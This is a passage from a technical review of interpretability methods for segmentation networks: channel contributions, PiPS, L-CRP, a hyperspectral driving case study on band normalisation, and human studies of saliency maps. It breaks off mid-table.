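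The pattern in the road example also occurs in trained networks. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) breaks down the margin between pairs of classes in a ResNet-50 classifier, using ten "concepts" per class, each a recurring combination of activations in the layer before the output. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the classifier often confuses, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled out. Like channel 1 in the table, one concept that ranked high for beagles in general mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds. Another favoured the foxhound. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with a beagle less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

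Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which moved the margin more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage of their ranking over a ranking by importance to one class was clearest for concepts that favoured the other class. They advise caution about the exact values because their concepts only approximate the activations, a problem that listing the network's own channels avoids.

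### What the weights cannot show by themselves

The weights are the same for every image, but the size of a weight means little without the activations. A ReLU's output scales with its input, so multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its activations ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by ten then cancels the change, and the network gives the same output as before for every image.

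| Channel 2 | Activation | Road weight | Pavement weight | Added to road | Added to pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rescaled | 10 | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

This argument is well known in other research areas. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) notes that a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights for this reason, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the rule with biases included. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) allows a separate factor for every hidden unit and says that its results extend to networks with pooling and skip connections. A U-Net has both, so each of its channels can have its own scale.

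If we count only weights above 0.1, channel 2 counts as evidence for pavement in the original network but not in the rescaled one. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues use such a threshold to compare networks, so their counts may partly reflect differences in scale.

Activations alone are no better. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded units from a network, shows that rescaling the units can produce almost any ranking by activation variance. Its own measure multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights, so the scaling factors cancel, as they do when an activation is multiplied by its weight. Training may well keep the scales of a network's channels similar in practice, but an engineer would have to check this, and multiplying the activation by its weight is easier.

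The products, and especially their differences between classes, are therefore comparable across channels and across networks. An engineer can average them over many pixels to summarise a whole data set. Channel numbering is arbitrary, so channel 2 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. An engineer can still compare totals across networks, such as the number of channels that make up most of the margin between pavement and vegetation.

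### Naming the channels

The list for the grey pixel gives channel 2 as the reason for the label. This explanation is exact but not very informative, because an engineer would also want to know what channel 2 responds to and which part of the scene activated it.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a systematic way to name channels. They combined several image collections into one with labels for almost 1,200 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. For each channel, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of the image, marked the area above the threshold, and calculated the IoU between the marked area and each concept's labelled area over the whole collection. A channel counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if their IoU is above 4%.

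This bar is a little higher than it sounds, because the marked area covers only about 0.5% of all positions. If trees covered 5% of the images, even a channel that fired on nothing but trees would reach an IoU of no more than about 10%. Names that fit badly can still pass, however. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the names described the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of an AlexNet classifier. In the last convolutional layer, people had found 194 of the 256 channels interpretable. They accepted the automatic name for 71% of these, and a name written by another person for 91%. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names. The method named one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", which could mislead a driving engineer. The method can also find only concepts that someone has labelled.

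Bau and colleagues also tested whether naming single channels is justified, or whether random mixtures of channels would be just as meaningful. They rotated the 256 channels, replacing them with 256 mixtures that preserve all the information, so a network that reversed the rotation in its next step would give exactly the same outputs. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

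These experiments used classifiers. In a segmentation network, a last-layer channel may respond almost only to one output class, in which case learning that channel 2 is a "pavement" channel would only repeat the label. A channel may also have no single name, because individual units often mix several concepts, as *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes. The paper adds that showing the images that most activate a feature explains the feature only if it responds to something in one place.

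### PiPS and the choice of channels

If the original channels are hard to name, one can look for mixtures that are easier. Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, do this for segmentation networks, following *EPIC* (2025), a similar method for classifiers. They leave the trained network as it is and rotate the activations $X$ before its last layer with a matrix $M$. They rotate the classifier's weights $W$ in the same way:

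$$Z = XM, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = WM.$$

Because $M$ is a rotation, $M M^\top$ is the identity matrix, and

$$Z\, W_{\text{new}}^\top = X M M^\top W^\top = X W^\top.$$

PiPS does not change the network's logits, so the mean IoU of a DeepLabV3 network on PASCAL VOC 2012 was 85.70% with and without it. Earlier methods that built example-based explanations into the network lost accuracy. One of them, ProtoSeg, reached 71.98%, compared with 77.69% for the DeepLabV2 network it was based on.

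Adamczyk and colleagues train the rotation so that each new channel is active in only a small area of an image. To explain a predicted segment, PiPS finds where in the segment a channel is most active, draws a box there, and shows boxes from training images that strongly activate the same channel. For example, an engineer might see the corner of a bus window next to similar corners from training images.

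The rotation also shows that the channel list depends on the choice of channels. In the road example, replacing the two channels with $(A_1 + A_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(A_2 - A_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and mixing the weights to match changes the differences between road and pavement from +0.4 and −0.5 to −1.0 and +0.9. Both lists are exact and add up to −0.1, but they attribute the decision to different things. There is more reason to treat the original channels as the network's own units, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately and the result of Bau and colleagues supports them. PiPS gives up this advantage for channels that may be easier to look at.

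PiPS also leaves out the weights when it ranks channels, using only the size of their activations within the segment. In the road example, it would pick channel 1 with its activation of 4, although channel 2 decided the label. The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations, so two networks that give identical outputs can get different example patches. Because PiPS searches only within the predicted segment, it cannot show that a hedge next to the pavement contributed to the error. Adamczyk and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the background out of the explanation, but an engineer may want to know whether the background contributed.

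Their evidence that people understand the patches comes from 26 participants, who rated explanations of PASCAL VOC scenes on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Mean rating | Meaning of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the example resemble elements of the image? | 3.15 | Partially similar |
| Do the examples in a row share one visual idea? | 3.56 | Partially consistent |
| Is the feature really visible in the image? | 3.60 | Hard to tell |

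Adamczyk and colleagues report that all three means are significantly above 3, though the first only just ($p = 0.043$), and even that is doubtful. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose statistic can't exceed 351 for 26 values, but they report 3,410.5. The test must have pooled several ratings from each person as if they were independent, which makes $p$ too small if people differ in how generously they rate. They also compared the ratings only with the midpoint of the scale, not with ratings of another method or of randomly chosen patches. The study measures how plausible the patches are, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. It gives modest evidence that they are plausible and no evidence that they are faithful.

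### Tracing a channel back to the image

Layer-wise relevance propagation can follow a single channel back to the pixels. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, introduces a version called L-CRP, which treats each channel as a concept. Its backward pass starts with a value of 1 at every output pixel that the network assigned to the class. At a chosen layer, the sum of a channel's relevance over all locations measures how much the channel mattered to the prediction. To make a heatmap for one channel, L-CRP sets the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero and continues the pass to the image. To show what the channel responds to, L-CRP collects the training images in which the channel was most relevant and crops them to the relevant part.

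In the last layer, the simplest relevance rule gives each channel its share of the logit. For the grey pixel's pavement logit of 1.9, channel 1 gets 84% and channel 2 gets 16%. L-CRP in effect extends this channel list to earlier layers, but like the list, it has the weakness of explaining only one class at a time. An engineer could correct this by running L-CRP for both road and pavement, starting from the logits themselves, and subtracting one result from the other.

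Dreyer and colleagues tested different ways of ranking channels in a U-Net trained on Cityscapes and a DeepLabV3+ trained on PASCAL VOC. They set channels to zero in order of importance and scored each ranking by how fast the logits of the predicted region fell, with a higher score for a faster fall. They also counted how many channels a person would have to inspect to cover 80% of the total importance.

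| Channels ranked by | Removal score, U-Net | Removal score, DeepLabV3+ | Channels to inspect, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, γ rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 22.2% |
| Relevance, ε rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 26.6% |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 32.5% |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 58.7% |

Activation is clearly the worst guide in both networks, which is evidence against choosing channels by activation, as PiPS does. A channel can respond strongly to something in the scene that plays no part in the label. The gradient did about as well as relevance or better, so the gain comes mainly from taking the output into account, and less from the particular rule. In earlier layers, however, the choice of rule does change the ranking, and none of the rankings is exact, as the last layer's is.

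The evidence for single-channel heatmaps is weaker. Dreyer and colleagues calculated how much of each channel's heatmap lay outside the object, then altered the background and measured how much the channel's relevance changed. These two measures had a correlation of 0.55 for the U-Net and 0.68 for DeepLabV3+, only slightly higher than the 0.50 and 0.63 they got from raw activation maps. The test also compares one L-CRP result with another, because it measures changes in relevance rather than in the predicted label.

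Dreyer and colleagues' best example tests an explanation against the output of an object detector, YOLOv6. L-CRP indicated that the detector used channels that respond to dogs when it found frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. An engineer could also switch off a "hedge" channel in a segmentation network, without editing the image.

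Dreyer and colleagues also found that one channel in the same detector responds to waves around boats, the folds of blankets on beds, and birds' feathers. A name that fits a channel for one class may therefore not fit it for another, so they recommend examining each channel separately for every class. For a street scene, this means looking at examples in which the channel contributed to pavement before calling it a pavement feature.

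### Transformer decoders

The channel list requires a last layer that multiplies activations by fixed weights. Adamczyk and colleagues say PiPS has the same requirement and applies mainly to networks that end in a linear layer or a 1×1 convolution. U-Nets and DeepLabV3 meet this condition. Transformers let every part of an image exchange information with every other part, but some can also meet it. SETR, for example, still classifies each pixel separately.

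Many newer networks work differently. In MaskFormer, which Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov (2021), in *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation*, introduced, a transformer decoder processes a set of learned vectors called queries. Each query $i$ produces a probability $p_i(c)$ for every class and a mask $m_i$ with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. A pixel's score for a class is

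$$\sum_i p_i(c)\, m_i(r,s).$$

An engineer can still split this sum exactly, but by query instead of by channel. Suppose one query assigns 90% probability to road and has a mask value of 0.5 at the grey pixel, another assigns 80% to pavement and has a mask value of 0.7, and both assign the rest to "no object". The first contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to road and the second contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to pavement, so the network labels the pixel pavement. No contribution can be negative, so evidence against a class shows up only as a smaller contribution.

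The reason for the label is harder to find. The network computes a pixel's mask value by multiplying the pixel's activations by a vector of weights, adding up the products, and squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Listing those products by channel shows why the network assigned the pixel to the segment, but not why it labeled the segment pavement. The class probabilities come from the query, which has gathered information from the whole image. The network also computes the weight vector afresh for each image, so it can't be inspected in advance.

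Removing the decoder doesn't restore the fixed weights. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero et al., 2025) replaces the decoder with a plain transformer that processes the queries together with the image, but still calculates classes and masks in the same way at the end. *Dictionary-based Framework for Interpretable and Consistent Object Parsing* (2025) comes closer to a readable design by tying its dictionary entries to classes in advance, although it segments object parts.

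Developers of driving systems may not need queries if they have few classes. Cheng and colleagues found that MaskFormer outperformed networks that classify each pixel separately when there were many classes, but only matched them on Cityscapes, which has 19. That comparison dates from 2021, so a developer would have to repeat it with current networks before choosing a 1×1 layer to get an exact channel list.

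## A driving case study: what extra colour bands contribute

After ruling out saliency maps, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared activations and weights directly to find out what a driving network gains from a camera that records 25 colour bands instead of one or three.

### Cameras that record a spectrum

An ordinary camera measures light in three broad bands: red, green and blue. Two materials can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still produce the same three numbers, an effect called metamerism. *CSNR and JMIM Based Spectral Band Selection for Reducing Metamerism* (Li, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows a street scene in which a piece of cloth and a patch of asphalt look nearly identical in the colour photograph, although their spectra clearly differ. If the cloth were a pedestrian's coat, a network with only the three colour bands would have to find the pedestrian by shape.

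A hyperspectral camera splits light into many narrow bands, often including near-infrared light that people can't see, so every pixel holds a spectrum. Many of these cameras scan the scene line by line or record one band after another, which distorts or blurs anything that moves. A car needs a snapshot camera, which records all the bands at once. *Hyperspectral Sensors and Autonomous Driving* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 commercial spectral cameras. Only four met the paper's performance thresholds for driving, and none met the car industry's temperature standard.

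The camera in the case study has a mosaic of tiny filters on an ordinary sensor. Each block of 5×5 pixels contains one pixel for each of 25 bands between 535 and 975 nanometres, mostly in the red and near infrared. Software estimates all 25 values at the centre of each block from the surrounding pixels. This reduces the raw image from 1088×2048 pixels to 216×409 and can mix the spectra of neighbouring surfaces, such as a painted line and the tarmac beside it.

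### The HSI-Drive images

The networks were trained on HSI-Drive, a dataset of road scenes that Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and colleagues (2024) describe in *HSI-Drive v2.0*. Its 752 images cover all four seasons and sunny, cloudy and rainy weather. Road makes up 61% of the labelled pixels, vegetation 21%, sky 6% and road marks only 3%. The remaining 9% form the class Other, which combines concrete, vehicles, pedestrians, glass and several other materials. In *Multi-Scale Spectral Attention Module-based Hyperspectral Segmentation in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the dataset extensive but its labels coarse and its wavelength range limited.

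The annotators labelled only pixels whose material they could identify with confidence. They left out many distant objects and all the edges between surfaces, so about a third of the pixels have no label. This keeps mixed spectra out of the training data, but the IoU can't measure how accurately a network places an edge. A network could draw every road mark slightly too wide without lowering its IoU, as long as the extra pixels were unlabelled.

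### Dividing out the brightness

A surface in shade reflects less light than the same surface in sun, and a network may mistake the difference in brightness for a difference in material. Per-pixel normalisation tries to prevent this by dividing each band's value by the sum of all the bands at that pixel:

$$\tilde{x}_b = \frac{x_b}{\sum_{b'} x_{b'}} .$$

Here is an example with invented values for three bands.

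| | Measured values | Sum | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmac in sun | 10, 12, 14 | 36 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.39 |
| Tarmac in shade | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 9 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.39 |
| White paint in sun | 45, 48, 51 | 144 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 |
| Leaves in sun | 6, 30, 36 | 72 | 0.08, 0.42, 0.50 |

Normalisation makes the two patches of tarmac identical and keeps the leaves distinct, but it removes most of the difference between paint and tarmac. The paint was four times as bright as the tarmac before normalisation, and afterwards the two differ by no more than 0.04 in any band.

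Real shadows are less uniform than the one in the table. The survey *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (2020) reports that one scaling factor per pixel explains most of the variation in a hyperspectral image. However, *Hyperspectral CNN Classification with Limited Training Samples* (2016) points out that a shadow reduces some wavelengths more than others, and dividing by the sum can't correct that.

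Overexposure causes a different problem, the loss of spectral information that normalisation can't recover. If a pixel reaches the sensor's maximum in every band, its spectrum is flat whatever the material. Many narrow bands help because they don't all saturate together. In one winter scene from HSI-Drive, a quarter of the image was saturated in the worst band but only a tenth in the best.

### Three networks and their scores

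Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues trained the same U-Net design on one, three and 25 bands. The single band peaks at 732 nanometres. They chose the three bands as the most informative. These have their main peaks at 771, 859 and 944 nanometres, all in the near infrared. Only the 25-band network received normalised images.

The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the IoU, as a rough guide to how much these scores vary. The figures come from *HSI-Drive v2.0*, in which the same group trained a 25-band network with normalisation three times on each of five data splits.

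| IoU (%) | 1 band | 3 bands | 25 bands, normalised | 25 bands minus 3 | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 97.75 | 98.48 | 98.11 | −0.37 | 0.47 |
| Road marks | 91.04 | 93.24 | 89.27 | −3.97 | 2.93 |
| Vegetation | 89.34 | 91.90 | 94.12 | +2.22 | 1.53 |
| Sky | 91.94 | 92.86 | 92.00 | −0.86 | 2.20 |
| Other | 70.29 | 77.23 | 80.94 | +3.71 | 1.79 |

The 25-band network does best on vegetation and Other, and the three-band network does best on the remaining classes. For road marks, even the single-band network beats the 25-band one. The differences for road and sky are smaller than the typical variation, so they may be due to chance. The other three differences are larger, but not by much. Some of the variation comes from some test images being harder than others, which would affect all three networks alike if they used the same test images. The real uncertainty may therefore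 be smaller than the variation in the last column, but the study reports only one score per network and class.

The scores also don't show whether a hyperspectral camera is better than an ordinary one, because the three-band images are not colour photographs. This camera can't produce colour photographs because it misses part of the visible range. *HS3-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes HSI-Drive, calls it an open question whether hyperspectral sensors offer a significant advantage in driving scenes. The choice of bands may matter as much as their number. Li and colleagues found that three bands they selected from 128, one of them in the near infrared, separated pedestrians and cyclists from the background better than red, green and blue did. However, they measured this separation in the recorded values, not in the output of a segmentation network.

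### Matching channels by their weights

To find out why the scores differed, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues looked at the 32 channels that enter each network's final layer. They paired channels from different networks by matching those whose sets of five class weights were most strongly correlated.

For example, channel 21 of the 25-band network matched channel 21 of the three-band network and channel 1 of the single-band network. All three channels had weights of about 0.2 for vegetation, sky and Other, and about −0.15 for road and road marks. A high activation in any of them is therefore evidence that a pixel is not road surface.

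Correlation is a sensible measure here because it is unaffected by the arbitrary scale of a channel's weights or by any constant added to all five. But with only five weights per channel, high correlations can easily arise by chance. If the weights of two networks were unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution, a given channel's best match among the other network's 32 channels would have a correlation above 0.89 about half the time. A strong match is therefore weak evidence that two channels correspond, unless its correlation is clearly above 0.89.

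Even a perfect match shows only that two channels have the same effect on the classes. For example, one might respond to leafy texture and the other to the upper half of the image, yet both could raise the vegetation logit. Because all three networks process the same scenes, the researchers could have checked whether paired channels respond to the same things by correlating their activations pixel by pixel over many images.

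### What the activations looked like

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues show six matched sets of activations from the final layer. The table summarises five of them.

| Role of the channel | 1 and 3 bands | 25 bands, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation, sky and Other | More even | Less even where the scene is varied |
| Road | Also active on some vegetation, less so with three bands | No such error mentioned |
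| Road marks | Sharper borders, but some activity away from the road | Softer borders, no activity away from the road |
| Vegetation in sun and shade | Less even | More even |
| Other | Active on the traffic light, especially with three bands | Hardly active on the traffic light |

The researchers conclude that the 25-band network makes good use of spectral information and responds more consistently in sun and shadow, but detects edges less well. They attribute the weaker edge detection and the low score on road marks to normalisation. They also find fewer channels with a weight above 0.1 for road marks in the 25-band network, although this count may partly reflect differences in scale.

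Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues next looked for edge detection in the 32 channels after each network's second convolution, which feed the shortest skip connection. Many layers separate these channels from the classes, so they could not be matched by class weights. Instead, the researchers selected the three channels they judged most significant and most alike across the networks. In the networks with one or three bands, these channels traced the edges of vegetation, a zebra crossing and a curved road mark. In the 25-band network, they were noisier and the edges less clear, but they already separated vegetation from Other, which the early channels of the networks with fewer bands did not.

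Normalisation could cause the noise, because dividing a dark pixel's weak signal by a small sum also enlarges its random errors. Normalisation also partly explains the steadier response to sun and shadow. If a shadow reduced every band by the same factor, the normalised input would be the same with and without the shadow, and any network would give the same output. The steadier response therefore shows mainly that the preprocessing works, and little about what the network learned from the extra bands.

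Normalisation hasn't solved the problem of strong sunlight. *HSI-Drive v2.0* also reports results for networks trained on separate weather conditions, all with normalised images. The IoU for road marks fell from 91.48% in cloudy weather to 76.69% in sunny weather, and the IoU for vegetation fell from 97.82% to 92.72%. The paper gives no matching results without normalisation, so normalisation may still have helped.

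It is also unclear what counts as a good activation. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues interpret uneven activations in the first row of the table as a sign that the network uses the spectrum, but treat those in the early layer as noise. Both interpretations may be right, but the images alone can't confirm either. The 25-band network's weak response to the traffic light looks like a disadvantage because the light belongs to the Other class, yet this network has the best score for that class.

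Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues had only eight pages in their workshop paper, which limited how many images they could show. But a few selected activations can't establish how a network behaves on 752 images. The researchers could have averaged the same comparisons over the whole test set, for instance by measuring how much each vegetation channel changes between sunlit and shaded leaves.

They also didn't switch off any channel to check its role. This test takes almost no compute in the final layer, because one can set a channel to zero or to its average value, keep the other 31 unchanged, and recalculate the logits without rerunning the rest of the network. If the channel with softer borders causes the low score for road marks, replacing its activations should change that score more than replacing those of a random channel.

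### Did the bands or the normalisation make the difference?

The 25-band network differs from the other two in both its number of bands and its normalisation, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues believe that the extra bands improved the vegetation score and that normalisation lowered the road-mark score. But normalisation might also have improved the vegetation score by removing shadows, and the extra bands might have made edges harder to learn.

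They made this choice because, they report, the 25-band network worked best with normalisation, while the networks with one and three bands were generally more accurate without it. They give no figures, but the pattern is expected, because normalising a single band by its own sum turns every pixel into 1 and destroys the image. Three normalised bands always add up to 1, so only two are independent. With 25 bands, 24 are still independent, so much less is lost. Comparing each network in its best form shows which system to choose, but not what the extra bands contribute, because the networks also differ in normalisation.

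The mislabelled pavement has the same problem. In the networks with one and three bands, even the strongest channel for Other showed no trace of the pavement. The scene contains both sun and shade, and if the pavement was unusually dark or bright, normalisation might have corrected the label without the extra bands. The study shows only pictures of the channels. A list of each channel's contribution to the margin between vegetation and Other would at least have shown which channels decided the label.

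An older experiment by the same group provides some evidence about the bands alone. In *On-chip Hyperspectral Image Segmentation with Fully Convolutional Networks for Scene Understanding*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and colleagues (2024) first trained a classifier that labels each pixel using only that pixel's spectrum.

| IoU (%), each pixel on its own | 25 bands | 3 bands |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 81.39 | 55.07 |
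| Road marks | 21.91 | 7.36 |
| Vegetation | 86.24 | 62.20 |
| Sky | 80.36 | 26.68 |
| Other | 38.50 | 12.45 |

Without any information about shape or surroundings, the classifier depended heavily on the extra bands. For a small U-Net trained on the same images, reducing the input to three bands didn't affect results for road or road marks, but results for the other classes got considerably worse. The U-Net could apparently recognise roads and painted lines from their shape and position, but it still needed the extra bands for more varied classes.

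Normalisation was the first layer of this U-Net, so it probably applied to both versions. If so, adding 22 bands neither helped nor harmed the segmentation of road marks when normalisation was the same. This supports the idea that normalisation, not the number of bands, lowered the score in the later study. However, the result may not carry over to the larger networks, because this U-Net had only about 32,000 parameters and the data set was an earlier version with 276 images.

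Extra bands don't remove every ambiguity either. *HSI-Drive v2.0* describes a black car that a 25-band network sometimes confused with tarmac, and finds no clear evidence that the camera fully overcomes metamerism in this case.

### Keeping the bands and dropping normalisation

A later paper by the same group, *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving* (Basterretxea, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and Echanobe, 2026), comes much closer to isolating the effect of normalisation. It used all 25 bands throughout. The group had also relabelled the images, adding about 1.1 million labelled pixels, and given the U-Net attention modules, which adjust the strength of each channel according to the image's content.

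They introduced a gentler correction for brightness, called scaling. For each image, an algorithm looks for the surface that reflects the most light, often a road mark or a white vehicle, excluding lamps and traffic lights. It compares this surface with a white reference to calculate one scaling factor for the whole image. This corrects for the dim light of a dull morning but preserves differences within the scene, so white paint stays brighter than tarmac and a shaded hedge stays darker than a sunlit one.

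| IoU (%), 25 bands | Road | Road marks | Vegetation | Sky | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation only | 97.64 | 85.33 | 94.55 | 92.89 | 81.79 |
| Scaling and normalisation | 97.83 | 87.27 | 94.60 | 94.14 | 82.50 |
| Scaling only | 98.04 | 89.97 | 94.46 | 92.05 | 83.26 |

With scaling in place, dropping normalisation raised the IoU for road marks from 87.27% to 89.97% and lowered it for sky from 94.14% to 92.05%. The result for road marks fits the earlier diagnosis, since the unnormalised images preserve the brightness difference between paint and tarmac.

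Without normalisation, the score for Vegetation hardly changed and the score for Other improved slightly. If the same holds for the networks in the first study, their gains on these two classes came from the extra bands. Normalisation appears to help with Sky, but the normalised 25-band network scored slightly lower on that class than the three-band network, which may have been chance.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Multiplying a whole image by one factor should make no difference if normalisation follows, because the factor cancels when each value is divided by the sum. The first two rows of the table should therefore be almost the same, with any small difference coming from a few very bright pixels that the software clips. But they differ by 1.94 points for road marks and 1.25 for sky. Either the clipping matters more than expected, or the scores vary by this much between training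 runs. If the scores do vary this much, the changes of 2.70 and 2.09 points from dropping normalisation are not much larger than chance variation. Basterretxea and colleagues report averages over five splits of the data without a measure of variation.

The results also don't show that looking at activations was necessary to find the problem. The formula for normalisation already suggests it, since normalisation removes brightness, the main difference between road paint and tarmac. Training the network with and without normalisation would have revealed the effect directly. Basterretxea and colleagues attribute the drawback to the loss of brightness differences between materials, and their paper does not cite the activation study.

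### An experiment that could settle it

The first part of a better experiment would train networks on three bands and on 25 bands, each with and without normalisation. All four versions would share the same design, data splits and image scaling, and each would need several training runs from different random starting weights. Comparing the two unnormalised versions would show the effect of the bands, and comparing versions with the same bands would show the effect of normalisation. Annotators would also have to label the borders of road marks in some test images, because the current labels leave out the edges that normalisation supposedly blurs.

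The second part would test whether engineers learn anything more from the activations. Two groups of engineers would receive the normalised 25-band network's scores, some sample images and the normalisation formula. One group would also receive the activations and weights. Before seeing the results, both groups would write down how they expect each class's score to change without normalisation. If the group with the activations and weights did no better, the activations would have added nothing to what engineers can already infer from the formula and the scores.

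The researchers would then switch off the early channels that appear to detect edges, in both the normalised and the unnormalised 25-band networks. If the diagnosis is right, the unnormalised network should lose more accuracy on road marks than the normalised one, because its edge channels carry more useful information. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen early channels would show how much of the loss comes from disturbing the network at all.

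## Studies with people: do the maps help anyone find errors?

Researchers have compared people who see a saliency map with people who don't, to test whether the map helps them judge a network. The main experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used image classifiers, and most participants were lay people from online platforms. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people read heatmaps in general than of how engineers would use them on a segmentation network.

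Experiments that set people a task with right and wrong answers are more informative than asking them what they think of a map. Crowd workers who compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM found Grad-CAM better focused, although its maps misrepresented the network's calculation. The 26 people who rated Adamczyk and colleagues' example patches looked at segmented scenes but had no errors to find.

### Judging one prediction at a time

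Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half of them saw everyday ImageNet photographs and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. Some participants had only the label and the confidence score. Others also received one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
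- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that maximises the class score
- a heatmap from a separate network, which marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

On unaltered ImageNet photographs, a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence made the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. People did better than the rule by about six to eight percentage points with all three kinds of heatmap, including the one that didn't depend on the classifier. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from drawing attention to the object, which doesn't require explaining the network.

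These percentages also reflect how often each type of image occurs in ImageNet, where the classifier labels 73% of photographs correctly. Nguyen and colleagues report that most aids made people more willing to accept a label. That helps when most labels are right, but it also leads people to accept more wrong ones. In the full test, about two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because of adversarial changes to the image. People with Grad-CAM were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people with no visual aid and 76.1% for people shown similar training images.

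Dog breeds were harder. Accuracy in the full test was 61.7% without a visual aid, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 56.7% with extremal perturbation. Only extremal perturbation was significantly worse than no aid, so the evidence of harm from saliency maps comes mainly from one method. The heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breed.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar images averaged 76.7%. These participants are the most similar to engineers, but the groups are very small and no researcher worked without an aid, so the result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped them.

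### Why a wrong prediction can look right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation in 19 experiments with 950 online participants, 50 in each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and tried to pick the correct class. For the heatmap methods, they also picked the class they thought the network had chosen. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

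| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's class | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

With the bird photographs, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When the network was wrong, they picked the correct class about as often as by guessing (25%). However, they identified the network's own choice more than half the time, so the maps did show which class it favoured, but not whether that class was correct.

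This result is to be expected even when the map is faithful. If a network mislabels pavement as vegetation, a faithful map shows which part of the image led to that label. When the highlighted area covers the mislabelled patch, the map looks much like one for a correctly labelled hedge. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the reader's mistake as confirmation bias: people see that a map highlights the object, conclude that the network used it, and accept the map as correct, although the network may have used features that people wouldn't.

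The HIVE results alone don't prove that maps cause misplaced confidence. People may just tend to answer yes, and no group judged the predictions without an explanation for comparison. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the class names were hidden. The adversarial dog pictures in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues are better evidence. All the pictures were labeled wrongly, and people who saw a heatmap or similar images tended to agree with the wrong labels more than people who saw only the confidence score.

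*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales, and for presenting explanations differently from how the network uses them. These objections concern explanations that compare an image with training examples, and they matter less for the Grad-CAM results.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, participants required it to be 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving, and 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses. They therefore valued explanations more when the risk was higher, even though the explanations had done little to help them recognise errors.

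### Where maps did help

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps can teach people how a network behaves, rather than whether they help people check single predictions. They recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could not give away the answer. One control group studied heatmaps that marked visually conspicuous areas and were made without using the network.

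| Network's answer predicted correctly, last round | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
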